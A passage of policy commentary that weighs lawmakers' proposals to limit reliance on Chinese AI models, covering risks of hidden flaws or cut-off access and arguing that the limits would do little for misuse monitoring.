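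The chairs' proposals make more sense as protection against other dangers. A power company that depends on a Chinese model could be harmed if the model had a hidden flaw, or if the Chinese government restricted access to later versions, as it has reportedly considered doing. Limits on use and a record of which products use which models could reduce both risks, but would raise costs for the companies affected.

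They would do little for misuse monitoring. If a federal contractor replaced a Chinese model with an American open-weight one on the same host, the hosting company could still see the contractor's requests. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that advanced in September and would also encourage people to use American open models. If such efforts produce stronger American weights, offenders can download those too.
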